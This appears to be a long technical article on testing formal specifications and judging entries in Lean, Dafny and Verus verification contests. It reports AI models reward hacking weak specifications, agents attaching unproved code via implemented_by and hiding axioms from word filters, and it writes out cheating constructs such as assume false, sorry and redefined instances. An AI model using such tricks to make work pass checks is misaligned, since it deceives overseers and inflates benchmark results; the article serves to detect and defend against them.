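A strong, correct specification can still make a task trivial. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a task about the remaining area of a farm. The specification includes a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, which computes ab − a − b + 1, and the postcondition requires the result to equal the helper's value. An entrant can therefore write `result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`. This program is correct and would satisfy a customer who needed the area, but the task fails if it is meant to test whether entrants can find the formula.

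In Dafny, the organiser can declare the helper `ghost`, so that the verifier can use it but the running program cannot. But the entrant can still copy the formula by hand. Where possible, it is better to describe the answer by its properties. The repaired sorting specification does this, since "ascending order, same elements" contains no sorting method. For the farm, the formula is the entire answer, so the organiser should probably drop the task.

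*SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark built from real software issues, describes a subtler leak. One task, from the web framework Django, concerns a fast way to delete database records without extra queries. The specification represented the database as an object with fields that a program could read. One wrong program read the database's count of removals before deleting anything. Another ignored the value that the deletion returned and copied the database's report of the last removal instead. Both passed verification, although a real program would need an extra query to learn either number. The benchmark's developers rewrote the specification so that the program cannot access any of those fields, instead of adding a postcondition against each trick. This also blocks variants that nobody has tried yet.

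### What a model learned from weak specifications

Tan found the farm example while studying a language model trained by reinforcement learning on Dafny tasks. Tan trained the model, a fairly small open one called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 618 tasks and set aside another 265 for validation. Each task had an English description, a specification and a method with an empty body. During training, the model wrote eight completions per task. A completion scored 1 if it built and verified, 0.1 if it built but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Completions that changed the `requires` or `ensures` lines, or used a bypass such as `assume false`, also scored 0.

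The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539. The thesis's abstract presents the first two figures as percentages of "verified reward", but the partial credit makes them hard to interpret. A model would average 0.022 if 22% of its programs built and none verified. The peak is less ambiguous, because between 53% and 58% of the programs must have verified.

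Tan then read the model's answers to five validation tasks, which the training software had saved at regular intervals. The answers had quickly become short, and they changed less and less as training went on. For a task called Cowbell Packing, whose postcondition required only a non-negative result, the model wrote `result := 0`. Tan's table of failures has three entries:

| Failure | Flaw in the set-up | What the model did |
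|---|---|---|
| Trivial specification | The postcondition hardly restricts the result | Returned a constant or did nothing |
| Leaked solution | A helper function or predicate encodes the answer | Called the helper or branched on the predicate |
| Optimising for the build | Code that builds earns credit without verifying | Settled on templates that build |

Five tasks are enough to show that the model used these shortcuts, but too few to estimate how much of the reward came from them. Tan's formal "hack rate" would not measure that share either, because it counts only verified completions that changed the specification or used a forbidden construct. The shortcut `result := 0` does neither, so it would count as an honest success.

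The third failure comes from the reward of 0.1 for code that builds without verifying, which has a larger effect than its size suggests. This partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from before it can write programs that verify. But the training method, GRPO, scores each completion relative to the others for the same task, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose one of eight completions builds without verifying and the other seven earn 0. Its relative score is (0.1 − 0.0125)/0.033, or about 2.6. If it had verified and earned 1, its score would have been (1 − 0.125)/0.33, which is also about 2.6. When nothing verifies, training therefore pushes the model towards code that merely builds as strongly as it would push it towards a single verified program. If one of the other completions verifies, the one that only builds falls below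 the average and the push reverses, so the distortion is greatest on the hardest tasks.

Tan responded by filtering the tasks in a broader benchmark, using Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how faithful each specification was to its description, how much of the solution it leaked and how difficult the task was. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 Dafny tasks. In a new run on these, the validation reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Tan considers this a stricter and more informative signal, which is plausible. But the filter also removed easy tasks, and the second run drew on more sources and used a different answer format, so comparing the two runs does not show how much of the first model's reward was undeserved. In a third experiment, a larger model could make up to four attempts per task and read the verifier's error messages between attempts. Training raised the share of held-out tasks that it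 verified from 5.4% to 31.1%.

### Vero's defences

Ye, Lou and colleagues designed the *Vero* benchmark (August 2026) with this kind of gaming in mind. It consists of 43 software repositories translated into Lean, with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications. In one mode, an AI agent writes the functions and proves that they meet the specifications. In the other, it receives finished functions and writes only the proofs.

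The agent can't change the specifications. It may edit any file in its own workspace, but the grader takes only the text between certain markers and inserts it into a fresh copy of the repository. The grader also rejects proofs that depend on non-standard axioms and looks for definitions that change the meaning of ordinary symbols. For example, an agent could declare that `≤` holds between any two floating-point numbers, which would make every list of them count as sorted.

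During development, Ye and colleagues found a trick that ordinary testing would have missed. The task was to compute the minimum cost of a path through a network. An agent defined its function as "the number that meets the specification's condition for a minimum cost, or 0 if there is none". This makes the function correct by definition, but gives the computer nothing to run. The agent then used a Lean feature, `implemented_by`, to attach a working algorithm it had proved nothing about. That algorithm matched the reference program on all 20,440 test networks. The grader now rejects any implementation file that uses this feature.

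Vero also gives no credit for a partly finished repository. Ye and colleagues argue that easy specifications can inflate a partial score, and that an unproved specification may hide a bug. The best agent configuration, GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote both code and proofs, but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. Giving credit only for complete repositories avoids the problem with Tan's partial reward, although it would give a weak model very little to learn from.

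The benchmark's most unusual feature is an audit in which an agent, instead of solving a task, can prove that no program satisfies a specification, that several specifications contradict each other, or that the reference program violates them. During development, the audit exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine repositories, and Ye and colleagues repaired them all. For instance, two rules for decoding the text format Base64 required different results for the character `=`. But the audit only finds specifications that demand too much. Nobody can refute `result >= 0` in the ladder task, because the correct program satisfies it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the audit cannot establish that specifications are complete, and rely on manual review for that.

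### Speed, crashes and malformed input

One of Vero's repositories solves the assignment problem, which is to match workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses the Hungarian algorithm, a fast but intricate method that takes 409 lines of Lean. Three of the four agent configurations replaced it with a 164-line program that tries every possible matching and keeps the cheapest. This program is almost a restatement of the specification, so it is much easier to prove correct. All three configurations proved all 19 specifications for it, whereas no configuration proved more than 12 for the Hungarian algorithm. With 20 workers and 20 jobs, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings to try. Ye and colleagues call the program "unusable in production", but none of the specifications limits running time, so it was allowed. An organiser who needs a usable program must either require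 a proof of a time limit or run the entries on large inputs.

Human developers leave similar gaps. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers, and found 16 bugs. They searched the protocols that coordinate the servers for bugs for more than eight months and found none. Eleven of the bugs were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

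Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and a server should then carry it out only once. IronFleet's program did this, but a bug in its specification was that it did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still verified. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission. They had promised linearizability, which in their understanding did not cover repeated requests. In Chapar, a test program should have checked that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. Instead, it checked for the post again at a point it reached only if the post was there, so the check could never fail.

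Several other bugs involved properties that no specification covered. A Verdi server ran out of stack memory and crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function responsible came from verified code, but the proof did not account for memory. A Verdi client could hide a second command inside a request by adding a line break, because the unverified code that packed the requests did not handle line breaks safely. Three research prototypes are too few to establish how common such bugs are, but they indicate where a judge should look first.

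A more recent case is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems covers every piece of data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte) and every compression level:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

This theorem would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. That was not a real danger here, because lean-zip comes with further proofs about the compression format and, according to de Moura, passed a test suite. More seriously, the theorem covers decompression only for data that lean-zip itself compressed, and not for files from other sources, which can contain anything.

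kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened in April 2026 when a Claude agent attacked the library. The blog's author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not know the code was verified and give up early. The agent then used fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of altered inputs to the software under test. In 105 million runs it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is an impressive result for a compression library. It did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

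Both bugs involve ZIP archives, whose headers give the size of the compressed data that follows. The part of lean-zip that reads archives requested that much memory without checking the number against the actual file size, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. The agents had proved nothing about this part of the library. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program depends. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own use to the size it was given. If a header listed 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the total exceeded the largest number that fits in 64 bits and wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and read the file into them with almost no limit on length, so the data could overwrite neighbouring memory. Lean's release notes (2026) list a fix in version 4.29.1, dated 14 April.

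Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which covers lean-zip's functions as written in Lean but not archives or the runtime. A specification for the archive reader could have prevented the first bug. It might require that, for any sequence of bytes, the reader return either the extracted files or an error, and never request more memory than a stated limit. Such a specification would also have kept lean-zip from triggering the runtime bug, but the bug would have remained for every other Lean program.

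## Testing a statement before the contest opens

An organiser can catch many of these mistakes by testing the statement before publishing a challenge, starting with the easiest tests. Most of the tests detect statements that demand too much, and it is harder to detect those that demand too little.

### Checking that the hypotheses can hold

The organiser starts by giving an example of an object that meets every hypothesis. One FormalMath problem fails this test. It describes a sequence that begins 2, 2, 6, 12 and is easy to continue on paper, but an organiser who tries to confirm in Lean that the sequence meets the formal hypothesis gets stuck at n = 0, where the hypothesis requires that 0 = 1.

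The object should be an ordinary case. Without the line `requires |a| > 0`, the faulty precondition for the sorting task still allows the empty list, so an organiser who tries only that list finds nothing wrong. But an ordinary example doesn't show that the hypotheses are right either. The hypotheses of the faulty Olympiad problem about midpoints allow 997 distinct points, but they also allow 997 copies of one point.

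For some problems, nobody knows an example that satisfies the hypotheses. Mathematicians prove theorems about odd perfect numbers, for instance, without knowing whether any exist. In such cases the organiser can try to prove that the hypotheses contradict each other. In Lean, this means replacing the conclusion with `False` and giving the result to an AI prover. In Dafny, it means adding the line `assert false`, which Dafny can prove only if the assumptions leading up to it are contradictory. Silva and colleagues run this check on every specification they certify as strong. They point out that a failed attempt doesn't rule out a contradiction, because the solver may not have found it. It is therefore worth some effort to find an example, which would settle the question.

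Hardware engineers have known this problem since the 1990s. They use model checkers, programs that test whether a design has a stated property in every possible run. A typical property is that the chip acknowledges every request within ten time units. A chip that never receives a request has this property vacuously, which Beatty and Bryant called "antecedent failure" in 1994. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites a report by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

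*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes one way to detect the problem, which is to check a second property, that no request ever arrives. If this also holds, the first result means nothing. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues published an efficient detection method in 2001. Kupferman and Vardi broadened the idea in 2003 to any part of a formula that doesn't affect the result, and commercial model checkers now include such checks as standard.

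### Counterexamples and negations

Next, the organiser looks for small cases in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. For the short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a search that starts at zero finds one immediately. Isabelle has had two tools for this for years. Quickcheck tries random values, and Nitpick uses a SAT solver to look for small finite counterexamples. The checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote for their benchmark audit draw on this earlier work.

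A search that finds no counterexample may have tested very little. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39 but not for 40. Random inputs also often violate the hypotheses, and then they don't test the conclusion. The ladder task, for example, requires a strictly increasing list of positive integers, which a random generator rarely produces. Silva and colleagues got no valid input for 478 of their 3,910 Dafny methods with plain random generation, and for 139 when they built the inputs to fit the preconditions. An organiser should therefore record how many cases the program tried and how many of them met the hypotheses.

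An AI prover can try to prove the negation of the statement, which may turn up a counterexample that is too large to reach by counting or that involves an infinite object. The organiser has to negate the whole statement. If the challenge says that every x with property H has property C, its negation says that some x has H but lacks C. When H is contradictory, no such x exists, so a vacuous statement passes both this test and the search for counterexamples. The tests for vacuity therefore have to come first.

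### What a successful proof says about the statement

The same prover can also try to prove the statement itself. A proof rules out only errors that make the statement false. A statement that is weaker than intended can also pass this test, and is usually easier to prove.

Suppose that 80% of an organiser's statements are right, 10% are true but too weak, and 10% are false. If the prover can prove every true statement, a proof raises the probability that a statement is right from 80% to 89%. If the problems are hard, the prover might prove only 30% of the right statements and 90% of the weak ones. Of every 100 statements, it would then prove 24 right ones and 9 weak ones, so a proof would lower the probability to 73%. A proof is therefore mild evidence that a textbook exercise is stated correctly, but a quick proof of a hard problem is a reason to reread the statement.

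Erdős problem 124 was an example of this. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that AI systems working on the same collection also exposed a missing hypothesis in problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in problem 480, where the Lean file had m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

The proof also shows which hypotheses it uses. If it does not use one that the organiser considers essential, either the problem is easier than the organiser thought or something else in the statement is wrong.

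### Deriving expected consequences

The organiser can detect a statement that is too weak by trying to derive facts that should follow from it. Mickus and Petkevičius give the example of the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all non-negative real a and b. In their weakened version, an AI agent restricts it to a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1. The file compiles, the theorem is true, and neither a counterexample search nor a vacuity test finds anything wrong.

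With a = 1/4 and b = 1, the intended theorem gives 1/2 ≤ 5/8. The organiser can ask Lean to derive this:

```
example : Real.sqrt (1/4 * 1) ≤ (1/4 + 1) / 2 :=
  am_gm (1/4) 1 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

Here `am_gm` is the theorem from the challenge, which may still have `sorry` in place of a proof. Each `by norm_num` proves that a number meets its condition. With the weakened version, the first `norm_num` has to prove 1 ≤ 1/4, so the example fails to compile. The derivation must cite the theorem, because Lean can otherwise prove the numerical inequality by calculation, however the theorem is stated.

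Definitions need testing too. In an interactive session that Mickus and Petkevičius analysed, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the seventh root of 12 as `(12 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 7)`. In Lean, this 1/7 is a division of natural numbers, which gives 0, so the "root" was 1. Checking that the seventh power of the root is 12 would have caught this. For the classification of finite simple groups, an organiser could test the definition of M₁₁, the smallest sporadic group, by proving that the group has 7,920 elements.

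These tests cover only the consequences that somebody thought of. An organiser who has misunderstood the problem will probably choose consequences that fit the misunderstanding.

### Ten broken binary searches

For programs, the organiser should test the specification on a reference solution, which should pass, and a set of wrong programs, which should fail. If the reference fails, the specification may be impossible to meet. If a wrong program passes, the specification may be too weak. Mutation testing produces the wrong programs by making small changes to the reference.

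Suppose the task is binary search. The program receives a sorted list and a key, and it should return a position where the key occurs, or a negative number if the key is absent. This is the organiser's first specification, with a reference program from which the loop invariants are omitted. (A loop invariant is a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop. Dafny needs them for its proof.)

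```
method Search(a: seq<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |a| ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures r >= 0 ==> r < |a| && a[r] == key
{
  var lo, hi := 0, |a|;
  while lo < hi {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < key { lo := mid + 1; }
    else if a[mid] > key { hi := mid; }
    else { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The organiser now breaks the program in ten ways. A program fails the specification if, on some valid input, it produces a forbidden result, reads outside the list or loops forever.

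| Change to the program | Input and result | First specification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Always return −1 | [5], key 5: returns −1 | Accepts |
| 2. Always return 0 | [3], key 5: returns 0 | Rejects |
| 3. Return `mid + 1` on success | [5], key 5: returns 1 | Rejects |
| 4. Return `lo` instead of −1 at the end | [ ], key 5: returns 0 | Rejects |
| 5. Set `lo := mid` | [1], key 2: never stops | Rejects |
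| 6. Start with `hi` at `\|a\| - 1` | [5], key 5: returns −1 | Accepts |
| 7. Set `hi := mid - 1` | [1, 3], key 1: returns −1 | Accepts |
| 8. Swap the two comparisons | [1, 2, 3], key 1: returns −1 | Accepts |
| 9. Loop while `lo <= hi` | [ ], key 5: reads outside the list | Rejects |
| 10. Set `mid := lo` | Correct, but checks items one by one | Accepts |

The specification rejects five of the ten programs. Programs 1, 6, 7 and 8 all pass because they return −1 although the key is in the list, and the specification places no condition on negative results. Adding `ensures r < 0 ==> key !in a` makes the specification reject these four as well, for a total of nine.

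Program 10 still passes because the specification does not limit running time. Its answers are correct, so no postcondition on the result can reasonably exclude it. The organiser has to decide whether running time matters, as it did for Vero's assignment problem. If all ten programs had passed, the most likely explanation would have been a contradictory precondition.

In Dafny, a mutated program can fail verification because the invariants written for the reference no longer fit it. If the reference has an invariant that the key does not occur from position `hi` onwards, program 6 fails at the start of the loop, even under the weak specification. An entrant can write other invariants, so a rejection is convincing only if the organiser also has an input on which the program breaks the specification.

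*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied mutation testing to 794 Dafny programs. It generated 118,458 mutated programs, of which 30,459 survived, meaning that they still passed verification. One person spent eight hours examining 284 survivors from 24 files by hand. Of these, 77 pointed to weaknesses in five specifications, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 were unclear. One of the five specifications, for a method that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the value.

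So more than half of the survivors were false alarms, and the share of rejected programs is a poor measure of a specification's quality. Silva and colleagues compared this share with certified labels for 324 methods that their tool could not settle automatically. Of the 72 strong specifications, 61 fell short of a perfect score because of harmless mutations, while 21 weak ones got a perfect score because no mutation happened to hit the weak point.

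On a sample of VeriEquivBench, their mutations exposed 404 weak specifications. A single mutation, which replaces the whole program with default values such as 0 or an empty list, exposed 73% of these with 0.6% of the mutated programs. This suggests that an organiser with only ten minutes should test whether the specification accepts a program that just returns default values.

Dafny can sometimes make the search for survivors unnecessary. Silva and colleagues write a short method that calls the program twice on the same input and ask Dafny to prove that the results are equal. Since Dafny reasons about a call only from its specification, a successful proof means that the specification allows only one result for each input. The proof rightly fails for the repaired binary search, because when the key is 5, the specification allows either position in the list [5, 5], which the organiser can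 accept.

### Comparing two formalisations

An organiser can ask two people to formalise the same problem separately and then try to prove the two statements equivalent. The step where the proof gets stuck shows how the statements differ. If the first version allows n = 0 and the second does not, the proof that the second implies the first will fail at n = 0.

Proving two statements equivalent does not show that they mean the same thing. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Lean's library contains proofs of both, so each implies the other, although they are unrelated. A better prover can prove more unrelated pairs equivalent in this way. With two of four prompts, a language model proved both directions for about two in five pairs of statements that were not equivalent in meaning.

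Li and colleagues therefore require a proof that turns each statement into the other using only permitted steps, such as rearranging its logic or rewriting it with an equation from the library. A program inspects the proof object to confirm this. In their test, this check accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs and none of the 104 non-equivalent ones. A rejection means only that no proof passed, so somebody has to review the rejected pairs.

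The trap is most serious for exercises and solved problems, where a prover can prove both statements outright. If nobody can prove or refute either version of an open problem, a proof that they are equivalent has to use one to prove the other.

Agreement between two formalisations is also weak evidence if their authors did not work independently. Li and colleagues note that a formalisation that copies a mistake from the reference will match it. The second author should therefore see only the informal problem. Even then, both authors may repeat an error in the source, as could have happened with Erdős problem 124.

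### SpecGuard

When a coding task is scored by tests, the tests and the written description both specify what the program should do. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) compares the two before any AI agent attempts the task. One agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program that computes the intended results. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the translated tests to the program. If a result differs from the one a test requires, Lean's kernel can certify the conflict.

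One task uses Django's function that prints a year with four digits. The description implies that year 1 should appear as 0001, but an altered test passes only if the output is 001. The Lean program pads the number with zeros, Lean evaluates it for year 1, and the kernel confirms that the result is not 001. The logic is trivial once the translations into Lean exist, so nearly all the difficulty is in translating correctly.

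Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, so that each contradicted its description. They compared SpecGuard with a judge that took a majority vote over five verdicts from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Outcome | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict certified in Lean | 51.1% | – |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
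| Broken task declared sound | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Sound task declared broken | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts, but SpecGuard has the advantage of usually reporting when it cannot decide, which the judge never did. An organiser who manually reviews every task that SpecGuard flags or leaves undecided would catch about 92% of the broken tasks, but would also review roughly 24% of the sound ones. That extra review is worthwhile for a contest with a few hundred tasks. Claude Fable 5 found more conflicts, 72.8%, but certified slightly fewer, 49.6%.

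A certificate shows that the two translations conflict, so its reliability depends on their accuracy. In a manual audit of 60 certificates, 52 were faithful, 2 were weak and 6 were spurious. In one case, the task required a plotting library to save an image, while the altered test required an error. The Lean translation could not represent an error, so the connecting code returned "test failed" whatever the test required, which made the proof vacuous even though the verdict was correct.

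The certification rate probably also makes the method look slightly better than it is. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test checked behaviour that the description never mentions. Biyani and Dvijotham consider "inconclusive" the right answer for these tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol produced certificates in 32% of the runs on them. Those certificates count as successes because every test in the experiment was wrong by design.

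SpecGuard also found nine of 22 real conflicts collected from recent GitHub projects, eight of them with a Lean certificate. It declared one task sound and was inconclusive on the other twelve. The rate is modest, but the cases were not selected for being easy to formalise. Like Vero's audit, SpecGuard cannot detect requirements that are too lax, so the organiser still needs mutation testing.

### Errors that only an outside comparison can find

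Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, describe an AI system that learns the rules of an unfamiliar computer game by playing it. The system writes the rules in Lean and can then prove, for example, that nobody can win a level within a given budget. To find out which mistakes their checks would catch, they deliberately inserted errors into three of these models:

| Inserted error | Caught |
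|---|---|
| Invalid proof certificate | 12 of 12 |
| Mismatch between the Python and Lean versions of the rules | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous theorem statement | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model | 0 of 18 |
| Statement about the wrong goal or an old version of the model | 0 of 6 |

The kernel accepted the vacuous theorems, but a separate audit of the statements flagged them. Neither the kernel nor the audit caught any of the 24 errors in the last two rows. A wrong rule can be consistent with the rest of the model, and Lean contains no separate description of the actual game to check the rule against. The numbers are small, but for this reason a larger experiment would probably show the same pattern.

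The system also made such an error without sabotage. In one run, it proved that winning a level takes at least 20 units, although the true minimum is 19. Its version of the rules left out that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it. After being told only that a win with fewer units existed, it went back to the game, found the missing rule and proved the correct bound. A contest organiser can look for such errors in a similar way, by checking the formal statement against a known answer or a reference solution that somebody obtained without using that statement.

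When there is no such answer, a reviewer who did not write the statement has to make the comparison. It helps if the reviewer first reads only the Lean version, writes down in ordinary language what it requires, and then compares this with the original problem. Someone who reads the original first tends to read its meaning into the Lean version. According to Mickus and Petkevičius, the reviewer has to check the statement and every definition it depends on that is not in the trusted library, but can ignore lemmas that appear only in the proof.

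A list of those definitions is worth preparing. Pan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a model of a game, with one rule wrong, and a valid proof based on it, and asked for a move where the model and the game differ. On one level of the game, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs. With a list of the rules that the proof used, it succeeded in 29, almost as many as the 30 when it was told which rule was wrong. The list helped much less on a harder level, where it raised successes from 1 to 3 in 21 runs.

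AI reviewers can do some of this work, but they make different kinds of errors. Mickus and Petkevičius cite an evaluation in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weakened. GPT-6 Sol approved no weakened statements, but it recognised only 52.4% of the correct ones. The second kind of reviewer is better for a contest because a false alarm takes someone an hour to resolve, while a weakened statement can lose the organiser the prize money. A person should still check the final version against the source. If that person changes anything, even a single inequality sign, the organiser has to run the earlier tests again.

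## Rejecting entries that add assumptions or change the statement

Testing a challenge in advance is of little use if the judge then accepts an entry that proves something else, or one that assumes what it should prove. The possible tricks are easiest to see in a challenge that nobody can solve honestly. Suppose the organiser fixes the number in the earlier two-line example at 5:

```
def large : Nat := 5
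theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

The theorem is false, so any check that accepts a proof of it has missed something.

### What an entry can bring in

An entrant can leave `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean still compiles the file, with a warning, and records that the theorem depends on an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. If the entrant moves the `sorry` into a helper lemma and derives the theorem from that lemma, the warning appears at the lemma instead. Lean gives no warning if the entrant declares `37 < 5` as an axiom.

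Entrants can also exploit compiled code. The tactic `decide` has the kernel evaluate a claim, which is slow for large calculations. `native_decide` instead compiles the claim, runs the resulting program and accepts its answer. The proof then relies on Lean's compiler and on every piece of fast code that a library substitutes for a definition, for example with `implemented_by`. If a substitute gives a different result from its definition, an entrant can use the difference to prove something false. An entrant can also write such a substitute deliberately.

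Lean has changed how it reports this. Up to version 4.28, every proof that used native evaluation depended on an axiom named `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, as the Lean Language Reference explains, `native_decide` has introduced a separate axiom for each computation, with `_native` in its name, and version 4.35 removed the old mechanism. A judge can now see how many computations in a proof rely on the compiler. But a script that looks for `Lean.trustCompiler` will miss this reliance in newer proofs, which depend on the compiler just as much.

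An entry can also avoid the kernel. Lean keeps a record, called the environment, of everything a file has defined and proved so far, and the kernel normally checks each theorem before Lean adds it. But a Lean file can run code that edits the environment directly, and an entry can use this to insert a theorem `37 < 5` that the kernel never checked, without adding a new axiom. Rute (2025) lists a stranger variant in *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion on Lean's forum, which is to crash Lean so that it reports no error but never records the theorem.

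Finally, the entrant can give a valid proof of a different theorem. One obvious way is to change `large` to 38. Changing the meaning of `<` is harder to notice. Lean takes that meaning from a declaration called an instance, and an entry can declare its own instance that makes every number less than every other. The line `theorem large_lt : 37 < large` then stays exactly the same, but its proof is trivial.

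### Assumptions in Verus and Dafny

Verifiers that rely on a solver have similar features. This entry for the earlier Dafny task `Triple` always returns 0, and Dafny accepts it:

```
method Triple(q: int) returns (r: int)
  requires q > 3
  ensures r == 3 * q
{
  assume {:axiom} false;
  r := 0;
}
```

Dafny adds the assumption to the facts it can use to prove the `ensures` line. The solver then looks for an integer q for which `false` is true, finds none, and reports "unsatisfiable". The mark `{:axiom}` suppresses the warning Dafny would otherwise print.

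Verus has `assume(false)` too, and `admit()` is short for it. Its `external_body` attribute makes Verus trust a function's specification without checking the code, so a function specified to return a sorted list can return an unsorted one.

| What the entry does | Lean | Verus | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a proof unfinished | `sorry` | `admit()` | A lemma without a body |
| Assumes a fact | `axiom` | `assume(...)` | `assume ...` |
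| Relies on unchecked code | `native_decide` with `implemented_by` | `external_body` | `{:extern}` or `{:verify false}` |

These features have legitimate uses. For instance, Verus cannot verify the operating system, so a program that reads files needs `external_body`. The organiser can provide the functions marked `external_body` in the challenge and forbid entrants to add more.

The ban is harder to enforce than in Lean because the solver's "unsatisfiable" result doesn't come with a list of the assumptions behind it. The organiser has to look for them in the program, and should use the verifier rather than a text search because the verifier has parsed the code. `dafny audit` lists the assumptions in a Dafny program, and Verus's `--no-cheating` option rejects them. The organiser should also insert the entrant's code into a clean copy of the specification, as Vero's grader does.

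### Why a list of banned words fails

An entry can hide an added axiom from a search for `sorry`, `axiom` and a few other words, which is the obvious first defence. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman et al., 2026), a paper about a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, describes entries from two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, that did this on *FormalQualBench*, Math Inc's Lean benchmark of theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams. The entries did not exploit a bug in Lean, so they don't contradict Breitner's remark that he had not seen agents do that unprompted, but a judge looking only for such bugs would have missed them.

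A search for banned words examines the text before Lean has processed it. Lean files can define new notation and commands and run code that creates declarations, so there is no limit to the ways of producing an axiom without writing the word in its usual form. Adding each newly discovered trick to the list of banned words stops only the entrants who use that trick. The search can also reject honest entries, for example because a comment contains "axiom of choice".

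Listing the axioms avoids both problems because it examines the result of the processing. The environment records every axiom by name, however the entrant produced it. A program can start from the theorem, follow every reference in its statement and proof, and collect the axioms it reaches. The organiser rejects the entry if this list contains anything besides the three standard axioms. This allowlist covers tricks the organiser has never heard of, and it needed no change when Lean 4.29 renamed the axioms for native evaluation.

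FormalQualBench recommends running all proofs through Comparator, which applies such an allowlist and several further checks. The further checks are necessary because the allowlist can't detect an inserted theorem or a redefined symbol, neither of which adds an axiom. Hatfield (2026), in *zero-trust AI benchmark*, presented a set-up that banned 19 words, treated every warning as an error and listed the axioms. Lean users replied that some code that only appears to prove a theorem would still pass, and they pointed Hatfield to Comparator.

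Of 297 supposedly open conjectures, Hatfield's benchmark had verified a solution to only one, which Gemini 3 Flash proved in 178 seconds. The website presented it as one of Ben Green's open problems, but the formal statement was a trivial upper bound already in the literature. It seems that somebody had wrongly labelled it as open, an error that no check on the proof can catch.

### The `apply?` bug

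The tactic `apply?` searches Lean's library for a theorem that fits the current goal. It is meant for interactive use. When it doesn't find a complete proof, it fills the gap in the compiled proof with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean prints a warning. In versions before 4.20, a mismatch between universe levels, the labels Lean uses to avoid paradoxes about "the type of all types", could suppress this warning. The file then compiled without a warning, and its source did not contain the word `sorry`, even though the theorem was unproved.

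DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 described how its smaller, 7-billion-parameter model combined `apply?` with certain lemmas about cardinal numbers to produce such "proofs". One of the three cases that Ammanamanchi and colleagues count is a solution to a miniF2F problem. The other two are the smaller model's solutions to problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a university competition.

A later audit suggests that the problem was much larger. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the 7B model on all 659 problems of PutnamBench, in Lean 4.15. They compared independent attempts with a tree search, which tries out different plans for a proof and spends more attempts on those that lead to code that compiles. They then listed the axioms of every proof that had compiled and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`:

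| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

All the removed proofs had passed the compiler and a search for `sorry`. With 128 attempts and tree search, the model's unaudited score was nearly twice its audited score.

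The table gives little evidence that the tree search steers the model towards the bug, even though the search rewards code that compiles. With 128 attempts, the audit removed 44% of the solutions from independent attempts and 43% of those from the tree search. With 32 attempts, the shares were 31% and 41%, but these come from only 4 and 11 proofs in a single run. Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search either. More likely, the search produces more solutions of every kind, including invalid ones.

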